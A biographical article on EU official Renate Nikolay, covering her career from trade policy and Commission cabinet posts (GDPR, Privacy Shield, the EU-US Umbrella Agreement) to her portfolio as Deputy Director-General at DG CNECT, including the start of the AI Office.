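# Renate Nikolay: her career from Commission cabinets to Deputy Director-General of DG CNECT

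## Law, diplomacy and EU trade policy: education and career to 2014

Renate Nikolay is a German lawyer and a senior official of the European Commission, the EU's executive body, which proposes EU laws and enforces some of them directly. Since 1 December 2022 she has been a Deputy Director-General, the second rank in a Commission department, at the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CNECT). DG CNECT is the Commission's digital department, and her responsibilities there include online platforms, connectivity, data and media, according to the International Institute of Communications' *Renate Nikolay*. She still held the post on 7 December 2026, when the European Commission's *Europe's technological sovereignty highlighted at UnitedXR Europe 2026* (2026) announced a speech she was to give in Brussels. Before moving to digital policy, she worked for some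 years on trade and foreign policy and then for more than a decade on justice, data protection and the rule of law.

### Commissioners, departments and cabinets

The Commission's political leaders are its commissioners, one from each member state, who serve five-year terms and mostly have a policy portfolio each. Civil servants work under them in permanent departments called Directorates-General (DGs), where they draft laws, conduct negotiations and handle enforcement. Each commissioner also picks a cabinet, a private office of political advisers who normally leave when the commissioner does. Cabinet members read what the departments submit, tell them what the commissioner wants, and bargain with other cabinets before the commissioners meet.

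Because commissioners decide collectively, a cabinet has to follow other commissioners' subjects as well as its own. In one cabinet, according to a European Commission staff list, the head of cabinet, Daniel Braun, handles management, strategic coordination and senior staff matters. The adviser who deputises for Braun covers the rule of law and AI liability, as well as competition, climate and energy, which the list marks as outside the portfolio.

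Commissioners recruit advisers from the departments because officials there know the files and the procedures. When the term ends, those advisers need jobs, and the departments get managers with political experience. Journalists have been suspicious of these moves. In November 2019 the Commission named three new directors, all of them from cabinets. One was Nikolay, chosen to run the Asia and Latin America directorate in DG Trade, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *European Commission appoints 3 Directors to its Directorates-General*. Reporters asked about cabinet members getting senior posts in the fields they had covered, and the Commission denied any "parachuting", according to Agence Europe's *Three new directors for Economic and Financial Affairs and Trade*. The charge fitted Nikolay less well than the other two, since she was then working for the justice commissioner and had left trade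 ten years earlier. She seems never to have taken up the directorship, as her later biographies list her in the same commissioner's cabinet until November 2022.

### Education and German government service

Almost all public information about Nikolay's early career comes from short biographies on the websites of think tanks and conference organisers. Several share whole sentences, so they are probably based on one text from her own office, and their agreement is only weak evidence that they are accurate.

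The fullest biography is *Renate Nikolay*, published by CERRE, a Brussels think tank on regulation. According to CERRE, she studied law at the Free University of Berlin and passed both German state examinations. The first examination completes the university course. The second follows about two years of practical training in courts, public offices and law firms, and qualifies candidates to work as judges, prosecutors or advocates. She also spent an Erasmus exchange in Grenoble, France, and took a master's degree in Washington, DC, as a scholar under Fulbright, the US government's academic exchange programme. The International Institute of Communications identifies the degree as a Master of Laws. These biographies do not name the Washington university or give her years of study.

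Her first jobs were with the German government. At the economics ministry she was private secretary to Germany's Sherpa, the official who negotiates for the country's leader before the annual summit of the large industrial democracies. A private secretary prepares and organises that work, and no source credits her with a larger role. CERRE's biography calls the group the G7, while a very similar one from the European Internet Forum calls it the G8. Russia was a member from 1998 to 2014, so "G8" is probably the name people used at the time and "G7" a later update.

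She then represented Germany in Brussels at its Permanent Representation, in effect an embassy to the EU. CERRE describes her there only as "a diplomat", but the Commission said she had been the counsellor in charge of external trade policy when it announced her promotion in 2022 (text reposted by IEU Monitoring, 2022). In that role she handled trade policy at working level, on instructions from Berlin.

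### Trade policy from inside the Commission, 2003–2009

The European Commission negotiates trade agreements on behalf of all EU countries, under a mandate from their governments. National trade officials meet it regularly in a committee to hear how the talks are going and to raise objections. In November 2003 Nikolay moved from the national side of this work to the Commission. According to the Commission's page on her career, she spent the next year as an administrator, the ordinary grade for a policy official, working on multilateral affairs and the World Trade Organization (WTO) in DG Trade.

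The job covered this same committee and Vietnam's application to join the WTO. The committee, now the Trade Policy Committee, was still called the Article 133 Committee in 2003, after the treaty article it was based on. A country applying to join the WTO negotiates tariffs and market access separately with each interested member, and must extend any concession to all members. A working party of members also checks its laws against WTO rules. Vietnam became a member in January 2007, more than two years after Nikolay had moved on. CERRE says she was "dealing with" the accession talks, which suggests she worked on them as a desk officer but leaves open whether she negotiated.

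In November 2004 Nikolay joined the cabinet of the new Trade Commissioner, the British politician Peter Mandelson. The cabinet's relations with DG Trade were uneasy at first. An official quoted in a 2005 article on European Sources Online said people in the department felt the cabinet consulted them too little, though another insider played down the tension. When Mandelson returned to the British government in October 2008, she stayed on with his successor, Catherine Ashton, who was also British.

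The biographies single out two negotiations from these five years. The first was the Doha Round, an attempt by all WTO members to lower trade barriers together, which began in Qatar in November 2001. Its possible effect on tariffs was modest. According to UK Parliament's *Developments in EU Trade Policy*, the average tariff that countries charged was 3.7%, and the average ceiling they had legally bound themselves to was 9.9%. The formulas on the table in July 2008 would have cut these to an estimated 2.5% and 5.7%, but ministers failed to agree that month. In DW's *Blow to Doha?*, India's WTO ambassador called Mandelson's departure soon afterwards "clearly a huge setback", and the article attributed Ashton's cool reception to inexperience. The round never produced the overall deal. The second negotiation was for a free trade agreement with South Korea, which the two sides finished negotiating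 in 2009.

Biographies of Nikolay differ on how large a part she played in the Doha and Korea trade talks. CERRE places her in "the negotiating team" for both, the European Internet Forum says she "followed" them, and Global Data Innovation's *Renate Nikolay* says she "participated in" them. The Commission's own page lists her only as "Member of Cabinet". The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because in Brussels following a file often means being the adviser responsible for it. In a trade negotiation, DG Trade officials normally run the rounds of talks, while the cabinet advises the commissioner on what to concede and goes along to meetings of ministers. Someone in that cabinet role could fairly claim either to have followed the talks or to have been on the negotiating team. It is safe to say that she advised two commissioners on the talks, but saying she negotiated them would be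 a stretch, and none of these sources says she led either set.

### Adviser to the High Representative, 2009–2011

The Lisbon Treaty, in force from December 2009, gave the EU a new foreign policy chief, the High Representative, who is also a vice-president of the Commission. Ashton was the first to hold the combined post and took Nikolay with her as an adviser.

Ashton's most pressing task was to build the European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, from Commission departments, staff of the Council (where the member states' governments meet) and national diplomats. The European Parliament only had to be consulted on the decision setting up the service, but it had to approve the budget and the changes to the EU's staff and financial rules that the service needed. Its members could therefore bargain over the whole design. CERRE and the European Internet Forum both say that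 Nikolay "led on" relations with Parliament during this work, and on relations with Asia, particularly China. Global Data Innovation says she led relations with Parliament and managed those with Asia.

Nikolay's post in Ashton's cabinet is the first Commission post in which the biographies describe her as leading anything. The claim is plausible for an adviser with a defined brief, but it refers to how the cabinet divided its work. Ashton herself negotiated with Parliament and Beijing for the EU.

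### DG Justice and the Umbrella Agreement

In September 2011 Nikolay returned to a permanent department, this time to run a unit, the smallest building block of a DG. DG Justice was itself young; ITPro's *EU and US look to form data protection agreement* described it as "newly created" when the commissioner in charge, Viviane Reding, was about to sound out Washington on the agreement. Nikolay's unit dealt with the other EU institutions on draft laws and with governments outside the EU. She stayed until October 2014. (The Commission's page dates her next job from January 2014, which would overlap with this one by most of a year. It is probably a slip for November, the month in CERRE's version.)

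Her biographies mention one negotiation from this period, with the United States on data protection in law enforcement. Police and prosecutors on the two sides were already exchanging passenger records, bank data and evidence under various treaties and national laws. The Commission argued in a memorandum, available as EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2016)237* (2016), that most of these had weak data protection rules or none. The safeguards had to be negotiated again for each new agreement. A group of senior EU and US officials, at work since November 2006, concluded in October 2009 that the best solution was a single binding set of principles. It was called the "Umbrella Agreement" because it would cover all such transfers. It would add protections where existing agreements lacked them and set a minimum standard for future ones, but would not itself authorise any transfer.

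The hardest question was access to American courts. The US Privacy Act of 1974 protected only US citizens and permanent residents, whereas Americans could already sue in Europe. In an example from the European Commission's *Questions and Answers on the EU-US data protection "Umbrella agreement"* (2015), American authorities mistakenly blacklist a European who shares a name with a suspect in a transatlantic investigation. The European may be refused a visa or even arrested, and cannot get a US judge to correct the file. The Commission's draft mandate of May 2010 already included a right to go to court in the US.

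The Commission opened the talks in March 2011, five months before Nikolay arrived, and the two sides were far apart. According to extracts from a Council document on that first year, published by the civil liberties group Statewatch, the American negotiators had authority only for an executive agreement that would not change US law or create new rights. They resisted a general duty to set how long each side could keep data. They wanted a broad list of permitted uses, including public security and some administrative proceedings. They also refused to let the agreement cover data that a company in Europe sends to a company in the US and that American police later obtain.

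At the 2012 meeting of justice ministers in Copenhagen, Reding and the US Attorney General, Eric Holder, reported progress on the data security, accuracy, transparency and independent oversight provisions of the EU-US data protection agreement. Permitted uses, retention and redress were still open, according to their joint statement, published by the U.S. Department of Justice. The 2013 revelations about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency made failure more politically damaging in Europe. That November, the Commission made the agreement part of its plan for rebuilding trust in transatlantic data flows, according to a later European Commission communication. In March 2014 the President of the European Council, Herman Van Rompuy, promised a deal "by this summer", according to Privacy Laws & Business' *EU-US 'data protection umbrella agreement' for judicial matters under preparation*,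 but the summer passed without one. A Commission note of April 2014, partly public as the Council of the EU's *EU-US data protection "Umbrella Agreement"* (2014), reported a common understanding on a large part of the future articles, but the Council kept the details classified.

Much of the text took shape while she ran the unit, but her own contribution is harder to establish. CERRE describes her as leading a unit "dealing with" the talks, while Global Data Innovation describes the unit as "overseeing" them. Reding and Holder put their names to the 2012 statement, and the 2014 note came from unnamed "Commission services". Neither document shows whether Nikolay took part in the negotiations herself, so the evidence does not establish that she was the EU's negotiator.

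Negotiators initialled the deal on 8 September 2015, after she had left, but the Commission refused to sign until the US Congress had legislated on access to courts. President Obama signed the Judicial Redress Act on 24 February 2016, and the two sides signed the agreement on 2 June. Věra Jourová, the Czech justice commissioner, was one of the EU's two signatories, according to the Council of the EU's *Enhanced data protection rights for EU citizens in law enforcement cooperation* (2016). Nikolay was by then Jourová's head of cabinet. According to the European Parliament's *Conclusion of the EU-US data protection umbrella agreement*, Parliament consented by 481 votes to 75, with 88 abstentions, and the agreement took effect on 1 February 2017.

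The EU got much of what it had wanted in 2011. The US changed its law, and EU citizens can sue there if an authority refuses them access to their data, refuses to correct it or unlawfully discloses it. Both sides must set and publish retention periods, and a US authority needs the consent of the European authority that supplied the data before passing it to a third country. The result on permitted uses looks like a compromise. The purpose must be fighting crime, but regulatory and administrative bodies may process the data further if their use is compatible with that purpose. The US seems to have kept its position on data transfers between companies, since the agreement covers private transfers only where a company hands data to the authorities under an international agreement.

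The agreement also leaves out cooperation between national security authorities, a large gap given that the Commission had promoted it as an answer to the surveillance scandal. Statewatch criticised that exclusion and quoted Marc Rotenberg, president of the American privacy group EPIC, who argued that the Judicial Redress Act did not protect Europeans well enough to justify the transfers.

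## Head of cabinet to Věra Jourová, 2014–2022: the GDPR and EU–US data transfers

Nikolay ran Věra Jourová's cabinet from 2014 to 2022, across two mandates. Jourová, a Czech lawyer and former minister for regional development, was Commissioner for Justice, Consumers and Gender Equality from November 2014 to November 2019, then Vice-President for Values and Transparency until 2024.

The European Commission's page on Nikolay's career gives February 2019 as the start of her work for the Vice-President. That cannot be right, because the Commission in which Jourová held the title took office on 1 December 2019, according to EEAS's *The European Council appoints new Commission* (2019). "February" is probably a mistake for "December". A Council of Europe conference biography dates her DG Trade directorship from October 2019, so she may have held that post nominally for a while. Weeks before the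 new Commission started, however, Agence Europe's *Names of heads of cabinet are becoming clearer* had reported that she was likely to stay with Jourová.

Most of a head of cabinet's work happens in private. According to a European Commission staff list, the head of another cabinet runs the office and handles relations with the President's cabinet, Parliament, the Council and the Court of Justice. "Hebdo", which also appears on the list, is the weekly meeting where heads of cabinet settle what they can before the commissioners meet. Since December 2014 the Commission has published entries on cabinet members' meetings with lobbyists, which give names and subjects but not what anyone argued. When the Commission's positions became public in these years, Jourová usually explained them.

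### The General Data Protection Regulation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's law on personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. The Commission proposed it in January 2012, when Viviane Reding was justice commissioner, to replace a 1995 directive. Each country turns a directive into its own law, and these laws had diverged, whereas a regulation applies directly in every member state.

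Under the GDPR, an organisation needs a legal ground for using personal data, such as consent or a contract with the person. It may collect only what its stated purpose requires, and it has 72 hours to tell a regulator about a breach that puts people at risk. People can ask to see their data, to have it corrected or moved to a competing service, and in some cases to have it erased. Companies outside the EU must also comply if they sell to people in the EU or track their behaviour there. For the most serious violations, regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

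Jourová emphasized the GDPR's fines. In March 2018 she was in Washington when news broke that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, she told reporters that a company doing the same in Europe after May would "very likely" face the heaviest penalty. Regulators could not fine Facebook under the new rules for what had already happened.

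Parliament had already adopted its position on the GDPR when Jourová and Nikolay arrived in November 2014. National governments agreed theirs in June 2015. Small teams from Parliament, the Council and the Commission then began trilogues, which are closed meetings to negotiate a common text. They reached a deal on 15 December 2015, and the law was formally adopted by the end of April 2016. Organisations then had two years to prepare before it applied on 25 May 2018.

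The Commission has no vote at the end of a trilogue, but it has leverage because governments need unanimity to accept an amendment from Parliament that the Commission opposes, and because Commission officials usually know the text best. As in trade talks, department officials normally do the detailed bargaining while the cabinet advises on concessions. The head of cabinet also talks to leading members of Parliament and ministers' offices when the negotiators get stuck.

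Nikolay's biographies credit her with a "key role" in the adoption of the data protection reform, but outside accounts of the GDPR credit other people. In 2017, the host of a discussion at the Washington think tank Brookings called Jan Philipp Albrecht, the German Green who steered the law through Parliament, its "prime mover" there. In Brookings' *EU-US Digital Cooperation* (2019), the host said that Jourová had led the trilogues. The lead negotiator at official level seems to have been Bruno Gencarelli of DG Justice, who headed the Commission's delegation in the talks with Parliament and the Council, according to Privacy Conference 2018's *Bruno Gencarelli*. That page is a speaker biography and no more independent than Nikolay's, but it describes his role more specifically.

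A head of cabinet can matter in such a process. The Perspective's *The case of the EU's Martin Selmayr* (2018) described Selmayr as a "key driver" in making EU leaders take data protection seriously. He had been Reding's head of cabinet when the Commission proposed the GDPR, and by the time of the trilogues he was running the cabinet of the Commission's President, Jean-Claude Juncker. Nikolay held Selmayr's old job during the last year of talks, so she very likely had a real part in getting the law adopted, but how large a part is unknown. She would have had much less influence over the basic design, which dates from Reding's time, although her unit in DG Justice dealt with draft laws and may have followed this one.

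### Safe Harbour and the first Schrems judgment

EU law restricts sending personal data abroad, since companies could otherwise escape the rules by moving the data. The simplest legal route is an adequacy decision, a Commission finding that a non-EU country protects personal data well enough for data to flow there freely. The Commission examines the country's laws and international commitments and drafts a decision. Europe's data protection authorities give a non-binding opinion, and national governments vote in a committee before the commissioners adopt the text. Parliament can object but has no veto. Without an adequacy decision, a company needs another safeguard, most often standard contractual clauses, which are Commission-approved promises that the foreign recipient signs.

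The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR, so in July 2000 the Commission approved Safe Harbour, a scheme that let American companies receive European data if they volunteered to follow a list of privacy principles. More than 4,400 companies relied on it, according to JD Supra. After the 2013 surveillance revelations, the Commission wanted stronger terms, and talks with Washington began in January 2014, according to a Commission communication.

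Maximillian Schrems, an Austrian Facebook user, complained to the Irish data protection authority about Facebook's Irish subsidiary sending user data to American servers. He argued that US law gave the data no real protection against surveillance there. The authority rejected the complaint, largely because the Commission had already declared Safe Harbour adequate. An Irish court then asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the Commission's decision bound the authority.

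On 6 October 2015 the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down the Safe Harbour decision. In its *Judgment in Case C-362/14* (2015), the Court held that national authorities must be free to examine complaints even where an adequacy decision exists, although only the Court can annul one. The Commission should also have established that American law and commitments gave protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, but it had looked only at the scheme itself. Safe Harbour bound companies but not the US government, and companies had to ignore its privacy principles when these conflicted with American security law. Europeans had no legal means to see, correct or delete the data that US authorities held about them. The Court added that giving authorities general access to the content of people's communications violated the essence of the right to private life.

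After the Court's ruling, better behaviour by companies would no longer be enough for an agreement, because the Court had objected to the powers of American intelligence agencies. A justice commissioner had little to offer in exchange for changes to those powers.

### Negotiating Privacy Shield

Europe's data protection authorities gave the EU and US until the end of January 2016 to reach a deal, after which individual authorities might act on their own, according to Hunton's *Safe Harbor Deal Between EU and U.S. Not Yet Reached as*. Jourová went to Washington in mid-November 2015, days after the Paris terrorist attacks, and later recalled finding it hard to concentrate on privacy there. The negotiators announced a political agreement on 2 February 2016, two days after the deadline.

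The new arrangement, Privacy Shield, was still voluntary, but it set stricter principles for companies and gave people more ways to complain about them. The US government gave written assurances that its agencies' access to European data for surveillance would be limited. It also offered an ombudsperson in the State Department to whom Europeans could complain about American intelligence agencies. The two sides would review the system every year. Jourová called the assurances "binding" and said the United States had never given the EU such assurances before, according to IAPP's *Commission, Commerce announce new EU-US data transfer agreement*.

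Her use of "binding" is open to question, because Privacy Shield was not a treaty and Congress passed no law to create the ombudsperson. The protection against surveillance rested on existing American law, a presidential directive and letters from officials. In DW's *'America First must not mean America Only'*, Jourová named two American texts as its pillars. The first was Section 702, the law that allows surveillance of foreigners abroad with the help of American companies. The second was Presidential Policy Directive 28, in which President Obama had limited the agencies' use of data, and which a later president could withdraw.

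The Commission's negotiators came mainly from DG Justice. Gencarelli's biography lists him as one of the lead negotiators, and Alston Privacy quoted him as admitting that national security access "was not an easy area" to negotiate. US officials from the Commerce Department and the Federal Trade Commission worked with members of the intelligence agencies, according to the National Law Review (2016). Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker spoke to Jourová several times and, when the deal was done, thanked her "and her team" for two and a half years of work. Jourová had been in office for only 15 months, so the "team" must have included department officials who were there before her cabinet. It probably included Nikolay too, but Pritzker's thanks are not evidence of what Nikolay did.

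### Critics of Privacy Shield and Jourová's answers

Criticism began as soon as the Commission published the documents. *Privacy Shield is the same unsafe harbour* (EUbusiness, 2016) argued that the US government had made no meaningful reforms and planned none. In April 2016 the data protection authorities demanded improvements, which led the negotiators to resume talks (Fortune, 2016). They revised the draft, national governments approved it on 8 July, and the Commission adopted it on 12 July (L24, *What is the EU-US Privacy Shield?*). Isabelle Falque-Pierrotin, who chaired the authorities' joint group, regarded the first annual review as the real test.

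Parliament passed a resolution criticising Privacy Shield on 6 April 2017. Albrecht, who had worked on the resolution, said in Greens/EFA's *EU Justice Commissioner must act now to protect privacy* (2017) that Jourová should not accept "non-binding declarations of intent or letters of assurance" from Washington. He warned that the Court might overturn Privacy Shield as it had Safe Harbour.

Jourová pressed the Americans to keep their promises. The new Trump administration had left the ombudsperson's job to an acting official, and seats on an American privacy oversight board were empty. According to *Tough Talk On Transatlantic Privacy, Once Again* (Ermert, 2018), she told Parliament's civil liberties committee that her patience was "coming to an end" and that the EU would suspend the scheme if it did not work. The data protection authorities had set their own deadline of 25 May 2018, the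 day the GDPR began to apply, and were considering going to court.

Later that month, after meeting the new Commerce Secretary, Wilbur Ross, Jourová sounded more optimistic. She still wanted a permanent ombudsperson and a clear account of how that person would investigate complaints. She also wanted the Americans to check the 2,500 or so participating companies more actively. The Commission did not suspend anything when the May deadline passed. In April 2019 she told the Brookings audience that the EU had waited almost two years for a proper appointment, and that things were now "going a good direction".

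Patience was defensible because suspension would have hurt thousands of companies and removed the EU's main means of pressure, and American cooperation had not collapsed under President Trump as many in Brussels had feared. But filling the vacancy could fix only part of the problem. Albrecht's objection concerned the legal force of the American promises, and a permanent ombudsperson would have had the same powers as an acting one.

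### The second Schrems judgment

After the Court of Justice annulled Safe Harbour, Schrems revised his complaint to target the standard contractual clauses that Facebook now used instead. The Irish judges sent the case back to the Court and also asked about Privacy Shield. On 16 July 2020, the Court annulled Privacy Shield but upheld the standard clauses.

In its *Judgment in Case C-311/18* (2020), the Court of Justice of the European Union found that the decision had repeated a central fault of Safe Harbour by giving American security requirements priority over Europeans' rights. The surveillance programmes went beyond what was strictly necessary, and for some of them American law set no clear limits on the agencies' power over foreigners. Europeans could not enforce the existing rules against the US government in court. The ombudsperson did not make up for this, and the appointment Jourová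 had spent two years demanding could not have saved the arrangement, because the office lacked guarantees of independence and could not give the intelligence agencies binding orders.

Jourová stressed that companies could still transfer data under other tools, including the standard clauses (Wahl, 2020, *EU-US Data Transfers*). This was true, but it made the ruling sound milder than it was. A company using the clauses now had to check whether the recipient could honour them under American law, and authorities had to stop the transfers if the recipient could not. The surveillance laws that had led the court to strike down Privacy Shield also applied to much of that data.

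By then Didier Reynders, who had become justice commissioner in December 2019, was responsible for the file. He and the new US Commerce Secretary announced "intensified" talks on a replacement in Reynders and Raimondo (2021), *Intensifying Negotiations on transatlantic Data Privacy Flows*. Gencarelli was in charge of negotiating it, according to a biography published by the OECD. Jourová's cabinet kept some connection with the subject. A European Commission staff list from the time of Nikolay's successor, Daniel Braun, shows that one adviser was responsible for coordinating with the justice commissioner.

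CERRE's biography of Nikolay, written after she moved to DG CNECT, credits her with a "key role" in negotiating "an EU-US data transfer arrangement", without naming it. The Council of Europe biography, from her last years as head of cabinet, credits her with a key role in the GDPR, the hate speech code and the European Public Prosecutor, but omits the transfer talks. The unnamed arrangement is more likely to be Privacy Shield than its successor, since Jourová was responsible for Privacy Shield throughout her first mandate. A substantial role for Nikolay in those talks is therefore plausible, but none of the outside accounts cited above names her. The case for such a role in the talks on the successor is even weaker.

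The Commission adopted that successor, the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, on 10 July 2023, and the EU's General Court dismissed a challenge to it by the French politician Philippe Latombe on 3 September 2025. Latombe appealed (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case C-703/25 P*, 2025), and the appeal was still pending in November 2026, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026). Schrems was preparing another case, after the US Supreme Court let President Trump fire, without cause, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the framework.

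### Hate speech and the European Public Prosecutor

Jourová preferred voluntary agreements with technology companies to new laws, at least in her first mandate. She said at Brookings in 2019 that the response should depend on how dangerous the content was. The Commission had proposed a law requiring companies to remove terrorist material within an hour of an official order, but it relied on a voluntary code for illegal hate speech.

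Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube signed that code in May 2016. They promised to review most valid complaints about illegal hate speech within 24 hours and to remove or block the content where necessary, according to EUbusiness' *Tech giants sign up to EU code against online hate* (2016). More platforms joined later, including Instagram in 2018 and TikTok in 2020, according to the European Commission's *The EU Code of conduct on countering illegal hate speech online*. In January 2018 Jourová told Euronews (2018) that companies were removing 70% of the reported content and meeting the 24-hour deadline in 80% of cases.

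Digital rights groups objected that the code privatised censorship by letting companies decide what was illegal without a judge. They said pressure from the Commission gave companies more reason to delete too much than too little. However, according to a question-and-answer text published by EUbusiness, the code covered only speech that was already illegal offline, and hate speech also silences people. In a 2016 survey, 75% of those who followed or joined online debates had seen abuse, threats or hate speech aimed at journalists, and nearly half of them said this put them off taking part.

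That addresses the concern that the code banned new kinds of speech, but it does little to address the concern about who decides what is illegal, since moderators had a day to apply criminal laws that judges can find difficult. The 70% removal rate in Jourová's figures shows that companies were acting on complaints, but not how often they were right to do so. The code became less informal in January 2025, when the Commission brought a revised version under the Digital Services Act.

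According to Nikolay's biographies, she played a "key role" here too, and in setting up the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates and prosecutes fraud against the EU budget. The Commission had proposed the office in 2013, before Jourová joined it. Some governments refused to give an EU body power over criminal cases, so 20 countries went ahead without them in 2017, and the office began work in June 2021. A head of cabinet can help bring willing governments together, but the evidence for Nikolay's own role is her biographies.

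### Disinformation, media freedom and the rule of law

Nikolay's biographies credit her with less during Jourová's second term. CERRE says only that she worked "on matters such as rule of law, media freedom or disinformation". Jourová had a new title and a broad brief but fewer files of her own, and she shared responsibility for the rule of law with Reynders. From 2020 the Commission published yearly reports on the courts, anti-corruption measures and media in every member state.

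Disinformation was harder to regulate than hate speech because most of it is legal. "Lying is not illegal," Jourová said in 2019. She favoured openness about political advertising, networks of fact-checkers and support for good journalism. The European Commission's *European democracy action plan* (2020) built on these ideas, arguing that citizens can form their own judgements only where free media and civil society can work without interference. In DW's *'Threats and intimidation should have no place in Europe'*, Jourová said the plan would help counter disinformation and foreign interference in elections. She also admitted that the EU had limited powers and needed the member states' support.

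In September 2022 the Commission proposed the European Media Freedom Act, which later became binding law. The act protects editorial independence and limits the use of spyware against journalists. Jourová presented the proposal with Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible for DG CNECT, and Nikolay moved to that department less than three months later.

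## Deputy Director-General at DG CNECT from December 2022: her portfolio and the AI Office

The Commission appointed Nikolay a Deputy Director-General at DG CNECT on 12 October 2022, and she started on 1 December. She was one of four people appointed to that rank on 12 October, according to Changeur in *European Commission appoints four new Deputy Directors-General*. The other three were already senior managers in departments. Two were directors, and Nils Behrndt was acting Deputy Director-General in DG Justice. Only Nikolay came straight from a cabinet. Apart from a trade directorship that she seems never to have taken up, her last post in a department had been as head of unit, eight years earlier. But heads of cabinet rank roughly with directors, so the promotion was less steep than it looks.

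In an announcement reposted by IEU Monitoring (2022), the Commission gave as its reasons for appointing her her experience of representing it at senior level and negotiating in Europe and abroad, her broad knowledge of EU policies and her management skills. It also cited her "advanced ability to lead the preparation of major regulatory initiatives" and the negotiations on them between the EU institutions.

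Praise like this is routine. When the Commission promoted Despina Spanou, another DG CNECT official, it cited her "broad experience and proven leadership", according to CBN, a Cypriot business news site. The subjects it highlighted from Nikolay's years with Jourová are more informative than the praise. They were media policy, the digital transition, data privacy, consumer protection and the rule of law, which fit well with the work on media, data and online platforms that she went on to supervise. The announcement did not mention AI or specify which directorates she would get.

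### How DG CNECT is led

DG CNECT drafts digital laws, funds research and infrastructure, and enforces some of the rules itself. The European Commission's *Communications Networks, Content and Technology* lists online platforms, digital markets and AI as its areas of enforcement. Roberto Viola heads DG CNECT as Director-General, according to the Publications Office of the EU's *Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology*. He answers to Henna Virkkunen, a Finnish politician and an executive vice-president of the Commission, who has been the commissioner for digital policy since December 2024.

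Below Viola, the department consists of directorates, each with a letter, a director and several units. Most directors report to a deputy director-general, who reports to Viola. A deputy checks the directors' drafts before they go up to Viola or the commissioner, settles disagreements between directorates, and speaks for the department in public and in negotiations. The Commission itself, not a deputy, adopts the big formal decisions, such as fining a company under the Digital Services Act.

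The EU's official directory, the Publications Office's *EU Whoiswho*, shows how DG CNECT was split between its deputies on two dates. *EU Whoiswho* (2024), dated 16 April, lists two deputies, Nikolay and Thomas Skordas. *EU Whoiswho* (2025), dated 16 November, adds Spanou as a third.

| Directorate | April 2024 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Artificial Intelligence and Digital Industry (Skordas) | Artificial Intelligence Office (Skordas) |
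| B | Digital Decade and Connectivity (Nikolay) | Digital Decade and Connectivity (Nikolay) |
| C | Digital Excellence and Science Infrastructure (Skordas) | Enabling and Emerging Technologies (Skordas) |
| D | Policy Strategy and Outreach (Nikolay) | Online Platforms: Economy (Nikolay) |
| E | Future Networks (Skordas) | Future Networks (Skordas) |
| F | Platforms Policy and Enforcement (Nikolay) | Online Platforms: Society (Nikolay) |
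| G | Data (Nikolay) | Data (Nikolay) |
| H | Digital Society, Trust and Cybersecurity (Skordas) | Cybersecurity and Trust (Spanou) |
| I | Media Policy (Nikolay) | Media Policy (Nikolay) |

Directorate R, which handles staff and money, is outside the deputies' groups and seems to report directly to Viola.

Roughly speaking, Skordas is responsible for the technologies and Nikolay for the markets and the rules. Skordas's directorates deal with AI, supercomputers, quantum technology, chips, cloud computing and future networks, and much of their work is funding research. Spanou took over cybersecurity, having once run the directorate responsible for it. Like Nikolay, she had been head of cabinet to a vice-president, in her case Margaritis Schinas.

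In November 2025, Nikolay oversaw 20 of the 39 numbered units under the three deputies, while Skordas oversaw 15 and Spanou four. Units differ in size and budget, so this is only a crude measure of her influence in the department.

### Nikolay's directorates

Every directory entry from April 2024 to July 2026 lists Directorates B, D, F, G and I under Nikolay, but D and F changed a good deal in that time.

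In April 2024, Directorate F handled all the department's work on online platforms. One of its units was responsible for the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on illegal content and systemic risks on platforms and search engines. Another was responsible for the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which sets competition rules for the largest digital platforms. Directorate D covered research strategy, planning, international affairs and communication.

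By November 2025 the department had broken up the old Directorate D and reused the letter for a second platforms directorate, Online Platforms: Economy, which took on the DMA and e-commerce. Directorate F became Online Platforms: Society, with three units for the DSA, one of them for the protection of minors and other risks to society. Research strategy went to Skordas, while Nikolay kept international affairs in a unit that reports directly to her.

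The change gave platform enforcement a larger place in the organisation, but the DSA side was short of permanent managers. In November 2025, Prabhat Agarwal, who had run the single DSA unit in 2024, was acting director of Directorate F and the only person listed for two of its three units.

The other three directorates kept their names:

- Directorate B covers telecoms rules, roaming charges, radio spectrum and investment in fast networks. It also coordinates the Digital Decade, the EU's programme of digital targets for 2030.
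- Directorate G covers data policy, along with accessibility, language technology and children's safety online.
- Directorate I covers broadcasting and media law, copyright, and support for the film and television industry.

Some of these labels suggest more than the job includes. Directorate G works to get companies and public bodies to share and reuse data. The GDPR, which took up much of Nikolay's time with Jourová, belongs to a unit in DG Justice, and another unit there deals with international data flows. DG CNECT enforces the DMA jointly with the Commission's competition department, which has its own directorate for digital platforms. Nikolay's speaker biography for MWC Barcelona, a telecoms trade fair held in March 2026, says that she "oversees the enforcement" of both the DSA and the DMA, which is a fair description of her role in the DSA but leaves out the competition department's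 share of DMA enforcement.

Her portfolio seems to have been stable in 2026. The Publications Office of the EU's *Deputy Director-General in charge of Directorates B, D, F, G & I* still listed the same five directorates and the international unit in July, the latest date for which the directory confirms her exact list. The Commission announced senior appointments on 30 September, reported in The Brussels Times' *EU appoints leaders for financial stability, competition, digital services overhaul* (2026), but none was in DG CNECT. The "digital services" in the headline refers to DG DIGIT, which runs the Commission's own computer systems.

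### From Directorate A to the AI Office

The Commission created the AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024, about six months before the AI Act entered into force. It put the office inside DG CNECT rather than proposing a separate agency like those the EU has for medicines and aviation safety. The office therefore has no separate legal personality, and its staff are Commission officials and contract staff under Director-General Roberto Viola.

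Little changed in the department at first. The directory of April 2024 still shows Directorate A under its old name, with Lucilla Sioli as director and four units. Two dealt with AI, one with microchips and one with the use of digital technology in industry. At the end of May the Commission was turning the directorate into the AI Office, with Sioli in charge and Kilian Gross heading its most important unit, according to Table.Media's *AI Office* (2024). Gross had run the unit for AI policy in the old directorate, which had been responsible for the AI Act.

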